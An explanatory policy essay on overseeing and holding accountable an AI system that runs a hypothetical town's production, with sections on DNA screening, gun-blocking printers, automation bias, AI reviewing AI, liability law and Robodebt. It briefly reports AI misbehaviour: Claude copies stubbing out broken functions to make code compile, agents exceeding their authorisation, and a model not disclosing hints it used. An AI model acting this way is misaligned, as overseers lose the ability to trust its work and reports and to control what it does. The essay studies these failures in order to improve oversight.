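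A law could also favour the companies that helped to shape it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, welcomes industry's support for mandatory screening but lists *regulatory capture*, where a regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates, as a risk. For example, large suppliers might support an expensive test that small competitors couldn't afford. She also suggests that access to the American market could persuade foreign suppliers to screen their orders. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34 per cent, so a lot of the supply falls outside any one country's rules.

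### Printers that refuse gun parts

New York and California have passed laws that could put an automatic check inside a household machine. In May 2026, New York enacted a ban on selling 3D printers without "blocking technology". The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) would require a printer to check each design file with an algorithm and print it only if the algorithm determines that it would not produce a gun or illegal gun parts.

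Under this wording, the printer must refuse to make a metal tube if the algorithm can't tell whether it is part of a gun or part of a bicycle. A law that stopped only files the algorithm had identified as guns would let the tube through. Which rule is better depends on how many bicycle parts it is worth blocking to prevent one gun.

The mistakes may be common, because gun parts look like other things. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, reports a warning from Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that printers might reject harmless pipes or an S-shaped wall hanger. The hanger resembles a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Lieb also quotes an employee of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, as saying the technology is mature and ready for this use. Physna has an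 interest in making that claim, and shape matching cannot show what someone plans to do with a part. If each of the world's more than three million printers ran one job a day, wrongly refusing 1 per cent of harmless jobs would stop over 30,000 of them a day.

New York's legislature left the hardest decisions to experts. A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend performance standards, and then a state agency has nine months to turn them into regulations. If the group concludes that blocking technology is not feasible, the agency does not have to issue regulations until the group changes its mind. The agency may keep a library of gun designs for software developers, so whoever adds a file to the library can affect what every printer refuses. EFF (2026) objects that the law says very little about what the algorithms must do. The legislature can amend the law, but the agency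 and its advisers would control the standard day to day.

California's version, which the governor signed on 26 September, depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards. The bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) requires the state's Department of Justice to start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking guns on 3D printers. If such a standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations, and the sales restriction begins a year after that. Even if ASTM had a standard ready in July 2027, the restriction might not start until July 2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) points out that the law's main requirement may never take effect.

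According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the state's bill would have required the state to set acceptable rates of false refusals and false approvals. The final law requires minimum performance standards but no longer mentions error rates, though officials could still include them. Without a limit on false refusals, a manufacturer could meet a requirement to catch nearly all guns by refusing half of everything else.

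Colorado chose to punish people who make guns instead of requiring printers to check files. Thubron, in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*, describes its law as close to the opposite of California's. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law* includes a similar argument, that governments prosecute people who make illegal things but don't require their lathes to inspect each job. Punishment avoids refusing legal jobs by mistake, and it works if the police can find the maker. It works less well for an untraceable gun, which the police may not learn about until someone has fired it. That is a reason to check files before printing, but only if the check can tell guns from wall hangers. According to Lieb, even the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' laws, expects the blocking to fail. Its chairman thinks criminals will change their designs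 or print elsewhere.

In the town, one managing system would run all the workshops, so people could not take a refused design to another printer. This would make the check harder to avoid, but a hobbyist whose bicycle part was wrongly refused because it looked suspicious would need a way to appeal.

### Faces in AI video

The film request already has commercial counterparts. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, users could record their face and voice and choose who could put them in videos. They could later withdraw permission or delete videos others had made of them. Requiring permission first is stricter than sending a notice and waiting for objections, because silence counts as a refusal. It suits the film better, since an objection may arrive too late.

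At first, OpenAI applied a looser standard to fictional characters and historical figures than to living people. Owners of fictional characters had to ask the company to keep their characters out of videos, until complaints led it to promise controls closer to those for living people. Users could also depict historical figures, and some made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, after his estate asked OpenAI to stop them, the company paused depictions of King and let representatives of other recently dead public figures ask for the same. Users also depicted the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, despite the rule for living people, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he and his union complained.

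OpenAI wrote these rules and could change them within days. That speed helped people who could attract the company's attention, but the company could relax the rules just as quickly, within the limits of the law. An assembly would take longer to correct a likeness rule, but also longer to remove it.

Software can easily recognise a famous actor's face, and his union can complain for him, but the resident's neighbour may never have recorded her face for any app. If the resident asks for a heroine with a crooked front tooth, a red bicycle and a particular laugh, the managing system may produce a woman everyone on the street recognises, without having compared her with any real person. To catch the resemblance, the system would need a record of every resident's face and voice, including those of people who had refused to take part. The town could instead show the finished film to a few people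 from the street before releasing it. This would protect the neighbour without a database, but those first viewers would still see a film that intrudes on her privacy.

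## Whether people can oversee decisions made at machine volume

Showing a film to a few people from the street before its release is a form of *oversight*, which means watching a system's decisions with the power to stop or change them. This works for one film because a few people can spare an evening. But the managing system decides more than one request every second, so the town has to know how many of these decisions its residents have time to check, and whether they would recognise a mistake.

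### Approving, watching and auditing

An official can approve each decision before it takes effect, as a planning officer does with a house. A controller can watch the system run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, as power station staff do. An auditor can check some of the decisions afterwards and order corrections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for similar arrangements. People are "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor the system and handle exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set the objectives and review overall performance.

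| | Time | Knowledge | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Enough for every request, before the build | The facts of the case | To refuse | Nobody punishes the official for slowing the queue |
| Watching and interrupting | Constant attention and a quick reaction | What normal operation looks like | To halt the system without asking its operator | The controller has her own instruments |
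| Auditing afterwards | Enough for a sample | Records that show why the system decided as it did | To order a recall or a new rule | The auditor picks the sample |

A controller in the town would face about 70 decisions a minute, too many to follow individually, but she could watch totals, such as the number of living cultures the system had approved that hour. If she took ten minutes to notice a sudden rise and stop the system, about 700 more decisions would go through. Watching totals is therefore useful against faults that affect many requests at once, but it would almost never catch a single wrongly approved request, such as one for a film of somebody's neighbour.

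### How many reviewers the town would need

Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing all 100,000 requests would take about 33,300 hours a day. If reviewers worked eight hours a day, five days a week, the town would need about 5,800 of them to cover all seven days, or one resident in 17. A town where machines do most of the work might have that many people to spare, but nearly all of them would spend their days reviewing requests for things like bookshelves and boilers, and few would want the job for long.

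Reviewing only the requests that the automatic checker refuses would take much less work. At the error rates used earlier, 46 people could review the 1,098 requests it refuses each day and release the 999 that are harmless. But they would never see the one harmful request a day that the checker approves, so the town would still get 365 harmful builds a year. Public pressure would probably favour this kind of review anyway, because people complain about refusals right away, but about bad approvals only after someone is hurt.

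Auditors could look for bad approvals by checking a random sample. About one approval in 100,000 is harmful, so the chance that *n* audits find none is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 300,000. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives the general rule that a kind of task should pass roughly 3/*q* audits without an error before anyone claims it needs no review, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable.

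The 46 reviewers could do about 1,100 audits a day, so 300,000 would take them nine months. The checker would let through about 270 more harmful builds in that time. The 300,000 figure also depends on auditors always recognising a harmful build. If they recognised only half, the town would need 600,000 audits.

Testers could learn the checker's error rate much faster by planting harmful requests and withdrawing any it approves before the machines build them. The checker misses one harmful request in 100, so about 300 planted requests would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. But testers can plant only the dangers they have thought of. *Counting the Bandages* cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that planted defects can make detection look better than it is.

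### When reviewers agree with the machine

Many governments already rely on human review to make automated decisions acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can get around such a rule by having somebody approve every result without reading it. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. They suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other evidence, but none defines the term precisely.

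Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms' decisions. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overruled algorithms that estimated defendants' risk, but frequently to detain people the algorithms had recommended releasing. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also argues that a weak human check can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the supplier blame a junior employee when the algorithm fails.

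His evidence comes mostly from risk scores and similar tools that predate AI able to produce fluent arguments for its advice. More recent experiments have found the same basic problem, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

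That difference probably overstates automation bias. The other doctors had correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that a course on AI's weaknesses did not make the doctors immune to its errors.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced ones' fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that on easy identification tasks, cadets at West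 Point, the American military academy, followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the general public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may the way the academy selects them.

The design of the review matters too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people were more willing to say yes after they saw a recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their threshold for saying yes shifted too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Giving reviewers more time might not be enough, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

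Mistakes were also much more common in some of these experiments than they would be in the town. The AI's advice was wrong in half of the doctors' cases and in 12 of the radiologists' last 40. A town reviewer handling 24 approvals a day would see a harmful one about once every 4,170 working days, or 18 years. With so little practice, she would probably do worse than the doctors.

One remedy with some experimental support is to give reviewers cues about where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three AI models from other families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to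 13.9). The interval is wide, and the trial can't show which of the two cues helped.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

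- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the amount of human oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

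Legislators originally planned for the rules on most high-risk systems to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 covers most of what Green's seven documents meant by "meaningful", and it names automation bias. But the doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and could ignore its advice, and they still made more mistakes. A town that copied Article 14 should also measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch. The Act might not apply to much of the managing system's work, since a checker for private films would probably not count as high-risk.

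### Software that outruns its reviewers

Software companies already use machines that produce work faster than people can review it. At most of these companies, a colleague reviews each proposed code change, called a *pull request*, before it goes into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double finished pull requests per engineer within a year. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

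The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half. Some of those reviewers may have read everything and found no fault, while others may have barely looked.

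The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures do not cover outages, hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. The lost human reviews may not have been catching much, or the damage may take longer to appear. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so others may not change as quickly. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, rather than skipping reviews because the queue has grown.

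Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote 1,300 lines a minute. One copy wrote each piece, two or more looked for bugs, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong.

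A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours to read the million lines that Bun gained. Sumner read some of the code, but he mostly watched the process and changed its instructions when it went wrong. For example, when he told the copies to make the program compile, they replaced broken functions with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewers and had the process fix the code instead of repairing each function himself.

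The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, on all six types of computer that Bun supports. Sumner later counted 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks the work would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected a released copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found that it contained the new version. People are therefore using the new version, though it may still have serious bugs.

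Bun is the best available example of one person overseeing work at machine speed, but the old program already worked correctly, and its tests could show whether the new one did the same. The town would often have no such check. The lakeside house has no earlier version to compare it with, and no test suite can determine how closely a heroine may resemble a neighbour.

### AI reviewing AI

The town could add a second automatic checker and build only what both approve. The first checker misses one harmful request a day. If the second also misses 1 per cent of harmful requests, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, false approvals fall from 365 a year to about 4. If it instead misses half of what the first one missed, about 183 remain.

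Two checkers that are each 99 per cent accurate can produce either result, so the town can't tell from their separate error rates which it will get and would have to test them together. Given 10,000 planted harmful requests, the first checker should miss about 100. If the second misses only one of those 100, their errors are probably close to independent, but if it misses 50, the second checker adds much less than its accuracy suggests.

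Checkers can make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data or because their records lack the same fact, such as a flatmate's medicine. Bun may be an example. Most of its 19 faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, and neither the copies of Claude reviewing the code nor the tests caught it.

A second checker can also trust the first one too much. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently language models, checked draft briefs. When they were told, correctly, that 30 per cent of drafts contained an error, all 40 reviews looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were wrongly told 3 per cent, 29 of 40 looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs. The false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of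 135 minutes of later trouble. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so the reviewers had the skill to fix errors but didn't put in the effort to find them. Hiding the first checker's verdict and reputation from the second might therefore help. The paper also cites a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information restored AI reviewers' ability to find faults in code, while warning them about it did not.

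Besides making honest mistakes, the managing system might disregard its instructions. In 2026, AI agents at more than one company went beyond what their operators had authorised, and OpenAI has reported that its newest model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. A second copy of the same system would be a poor safeguard, because whatever caused the first to disregard its instructions could affect the second as well.

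The second checker would also refuse about 989 more harmless requests a day. The town could instead send every disagreement to a person, which would take about 41 reviewers. If the two checkers were independent, nearly every harmful request the first one missed would be among those disagreements, so reviewing them would use people's time much better than reviewing a random sample.

### What better oversight would cost

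Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, show evidence that any human oversight they propose works, and wait for public review and approval. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, similarly recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. Under this approach, the town would test the checkers and the reviewers before they decided anything. This would delay a useful system by some months, and the town would have to repeat the tests whenever it replaced the AI.

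Once the system is running, auditors should concentrate on the most dangerous products. Suppose 1,000 of the day's approvals involve living things, chemicals or recognisable people, and half of the harmful approvals are among them. About 42 auditors could check all 1,000 and find up to 183 harmful builds a year. If the same auditors checked 1,000 approvals at random, they would find about four. But auditors who concentrated on dangerous products would check little else, so someone who could disguise a dangerous request as a routine one would probably escape. The town should therefore also check a small random sample.

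Residents can report harm that no auditor was looking for. This takes little to set up, but somebody has usually suffered by the time a report arrives, and some people would use reports to annoy their neighbours. If one build in 100 led to a report, the town would need another 42 people to read them. Reports would also miss harm that nobody notices, such as resistant bacteria spreading in the lake.

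For products that the town can't take back, a delay before release gives people time to find mistakes. If 200 such products a day each waited two weeks, 2,800 would be waiting at any time, and some would be medicines that sick people needed. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to test the products.

Auditors also need records that the operator can't rewrite without being detected. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the code in the next one. If a court keeps a copy of the latest code every hour, it can also detect a rewrite of the whole log. The log would take little computing, but it would put privacy at risk because it would contain everything residents had ever asked for. The town could publish the codes and let auditors open the entries only when they had a reason.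 Even then, the log would show only that nobody had changed an entry, which could have been false from the start.

A checker with a different owner is more likely to make different mistakes, and its owner has less reason to hide the operator's mistakes. Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that legislatures and courts will need their own AI to oversee a government that runs on AI, with people still in charge. The town would have to pay for a second system and let a second organisation see residents' requests. It should also check where the second owner gets its AI, because two companies that rent the same model may not be very independent of each other.

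Somebody outside the operator must also be able to stop the system. Fisher points out that human employees now limit abuses by refusing unethical tasks or telling the public about them, and that a fully automated institution would have no such employees. The town could give a court or the council a switch that doesn't depend on the operator's software. Stopping everything for an hour would hold up about 4,170 requests, and stopping the heating in January could kill people. The switch should therefore work on one kind of product at a time, so that the court could halt the release of living cultures while the boilers kept running. A council could misuse the switch to block a critic's film, so each stop could expire after two days unless a judge renewed it.

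## Who answers when a build does harm

A switch that can stop the next harmful build does not help a person already hurt by an earlier one. She will want to know what happened and whether anyone did wrong, and she may need money for her care. In a town with one managing system, the operator could blame the AGI and the council could blame the operator. The AGI has no money to pay her and cannot be punished by losing a job.

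### What accountability consists of

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The word "may" means that a forum must be able to impose consequences but need not do so. A parliament that questions a minister thoroughly and then clears her has held her to account, provided it had the power to censure or dismiss her. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that consequences can also be positive. A forum could, for example, reward an operator for a good safety record.

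People often use "accountability" to mean transparency, responsibility or liability. *Transparency* means that outsiders can see what happened, which a public log would achieve even if nobody had to answer questions about it. *Responsibility* concerns who had a duty or deserves blame, and a person can deserve blame for years without being questioned. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay, and an insurer can pay a claim without finding out what went wrong. Someone can also be held accountable without being liable, as when a minister resigns but pays nobody.

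### How much of this an AGI could do

An AGI could do much of the explaining. An official may not remember a decision from last March, but the managing system could quickly retrieve its measurements, its risk estimate and the rule it applied. But a fluent explanation may be false. In 2025, Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them. Newer models may do better, but the town should still compare the system's account with its records, and rerun the decision with one fact changed to see whether that fact affected the outcome.

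An AGI could also help a court by finding contradictions in the evidence. If the managing system judged its own conduct, though, it would be both the actor and the forum. A separate AGI would avoid that problem, but the dispute may be about whether a one-in-10,000 risk was acceptable, which is for the residents to decide. People therefore need the final say in the forum, whatever AI they use to prepare the case.

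The hardest part of holding the managing system responsible is penalizing it. If a court fined the system, its owner would pay. If the court shut it down, the residents would lose their heating. Nobody knows whether a shutdown would matter to an AI as prison matters to a person, and retraining is closer to a repair than a punishment.

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could owe compensation for harm they cause. An AGI could pay an injured neighbour from its own bank account, but only if the town required its owner to keep enough money in it.

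A court can examine an AGI's conduct, but a person or organisation must have the duty to appear, answer and pay. Choosing one is difficult because so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems to have made it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or each member for what she did. The organisation is the best choice for compensation because it has the most money, while individual accountability suits an engineer who falsified a test. The town should settle this before the system starts work, while nobody yet knows who will want to avoid blame.

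### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause some harm for which nobody could fairly answer. His argument has four main steps:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to be able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, even in principle.
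3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over some of its actions.
4. We therefore cannot fairly hold either of them responsible for those actions.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so he expected society to face the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his claim as a matter of degree, with people becoming less responsible as computers become more complex and harder to control directly. The second step fits an AGI well, because nobody could list in advance every organism it might design.

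The usual reply is that people chose to deploy the machine, and others can hold them responsible for that choice. The town's operator can predict from tests that the checker will approve roughly 365 harmful builds a year, even though it can't predict which ones. Similarly, we expect someone who keeps a tiger to answer for a bite even though she couldn't predict whom it would bite.

This reply has limits. Choosing to accept a risk is less blameworthy than choosing to injure a particular neighbour. If 100,000 residents voted to deploy the system, each made only a tiny part of the choice. And if the harm is of an entirely new kind, the operator may have found no sign of it in testing.

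Matthias may therefore be right that sometimes nobody deserves much blame. The town can still make someone accountable by deciding in advance who must explain and who must pay. He treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law has long made employers pay for their employees' mistakes, even when the employers did nothing wrong.

### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes a person with little control takes most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

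One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Both crews made mistakes, but engineers and managers had created the situations that made those mistakes likely.

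A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was the only one to face criminal punishment, receiving three years' probation after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

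In the town, the nearest person might be a reviewer who approved the bacteria after spending 20 minutes on the file. Before punishing her, a forum should ask whether she had the time, information and authority to prevent the injury. If she lacked any of these, the forum should question whoever designed her job.

### A neighbour falls ill

Suppose the town had let the automatic checker approve new bacteria instead of requiring a licence. The man with the bad stomach grows his culture, and it infects the woman downstairs. She spends a month in hospital and never fully recovers. A court would value her loss at $200,000.

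Under *fault liability*, she must show that someone was careless and that this caused her illness. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for carelessness in 1947, which compares the cost of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent. Suppose the operator could have run another test on each culture for $5:

- If one culture in 10,000 would otherwise cause such an illness, the test prevents $20 of harm on average, so the operator was careless to skip it.
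- If only one in 100,000 would, the test prevents $2 of harm on average. The operator was reasonable to skip it, and the woman gets nothing from the operator, although she is just as ill.

She would probably lose too if nobody could have estimated the risk, which is the legal version of Matthias's gap. Her claim against the man is weak unless he ignored the instructions or left the jar open. The council and assembly wrote the rules, but courts in many countries are reluctant to make public bodies pay for policy choices such as what error rate to accept.

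She could also sue the auditor that passed the checker, although it worked for the town rather than for her. Courts have disagreed about similar claims. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French firm that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found it liable to patients in 2021.

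Under *strict liability*, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but in product cases she usually has to show that a defect in the product injured her. For unusually dangerous activities, some legal systems require only proof that the activity caused the harm. A rule like that could make the man liable for keeping the culture, but he owns only $10,000. The operator can pay $200,000 and could recover it by charging each resident $2.

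Strict liability for the operator also solves a problem of proof. If 20 people on a street keep the same bacteria and a neighbor is infected, she may never learn whose jar infected her. The operator would be liable in any case, because it made all 20 jars.

A *no-fault fund* would pay once she showed that the bacteria had made her ill. New Zealand has run such a scheme for accidents since 1974 and, in exchange, bars most lawsuits for compensation over the injuries it covers. The scheme generally excludes infections unless they come from work or medical treatment, so it might not cover her. Whoever decides which injuries a fund covers therefore has a lot of power over who gets help.

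| | Fault liability | Strict liability | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who asked for the culture | Pays if he was careless with it | May pay as its keeper, but has little money | Pays nothing, or a small levy |
| Operator | Pays if it skipped a worthwhile precaution | Pays, at least if the culture was defective | Pays contributions that rise with injuries |
| Council or assembly | Rarely pays | Usually pays nothing, since it made no product | Decides what the fund covers |
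| Auditor | May pay if the law gives it a duty to her | Usually pays nothing to her | Pays nothing, unless the fund sues it |

The fund would pay the woman fastest, but it could pay thousands of claims without anyone investigating why the checker kept failing. The operator would also have less reason to improve if its contributions stayed the same after each injury. The town could combine the methods by paying her from the fund, recovering the money from the operator, and holding a public inquiry whenever several people suffered the same injury.

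### What the law provides

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive partly covers this case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

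The manufacturer can still avoid paying if the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence. The defence could matter a lot for a bacterium nobody had grown before. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, including injury, damaged property and lost data. The neighbour with a film made about her could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness, but she would need privacy law to claim for humiliation alone. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made carelessness involving AI easier to prove.

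Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Even when a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and challenge the result. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This ruling makes it harder to avoid the article by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends.

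Article 22 could help a resident if the system refused them a home. It would do little for the woman downstairs, because the decision to approve the bacteria was about the man's request, and she learned of it only when she fell ill.

Illinois has taken up audits in SB 315. An audit can reveal a weak checker before anyone gets hurt, and its report might later help the woman prove carelessness. But an audit does not compensate her, and a forum still has to act on the auditor's findings.

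The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump has called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it might suffer bad publicity, but an injured person could not sue under it.

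### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Governments have already automated decisions that harmed large numbers of people. Australia's *Robodebt* scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to identify people who had received too much welfare. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, to divide a person's annual income equally across 26 fortnights and compare the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight.

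Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income. The calculation would spread her annual income of $26,000 evenly over the year, giving her $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The government would then tell her that she owed money unless she could produce old payslips to show otherwise.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. Tribunal member Terry Carney found in March 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so his decision stayed unpublished and no higher court considered it. The department cancelled individual debts but kept running the scheme until November 2019, just before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

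The Australian government refunded about A$751 million and agreed to A$112 million in compensation over Robodebt in 2020. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could do little to those who had already left. Lawyers used evidence from the royal commission to reopen the case, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025. No minister resigned over the scheme, and taxpayers paid the compensation.

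The Dutch childcare-benefits affair lasted longer, from about 2005 to 2019. The tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud, or demanded back a whole year's benefits because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority chose whom to investigate partly by using a risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

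Dutch courts upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019, so appealing often made no difference. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later and he stayed in office. Each recognised victim can receive at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the fine only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

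Australia and the Netherlands both had courts, ombudsmen and elected parliaments. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals judged single cases well but could not make the department correct the rest, while the Dutch courts consistently applied a harsh rule. A managing system could find every similar decision within seconds of losing an appeal. The town should require the operator to publish each successful appeal and reopen all cases that relied on the same mistake.

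### Appeals in the millions

The EU's Digital Services Act shows that companies can handle appeals on a much larger scale. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must usually send the user a *statement of reasons* that identifies the rule it applied and any use of automation. Platforms issue billions of these statements a year. The user can complain to the platform for free, and qualified staff must supervise the response.

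According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million platform decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, but platforms don't have to follow its rulings. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

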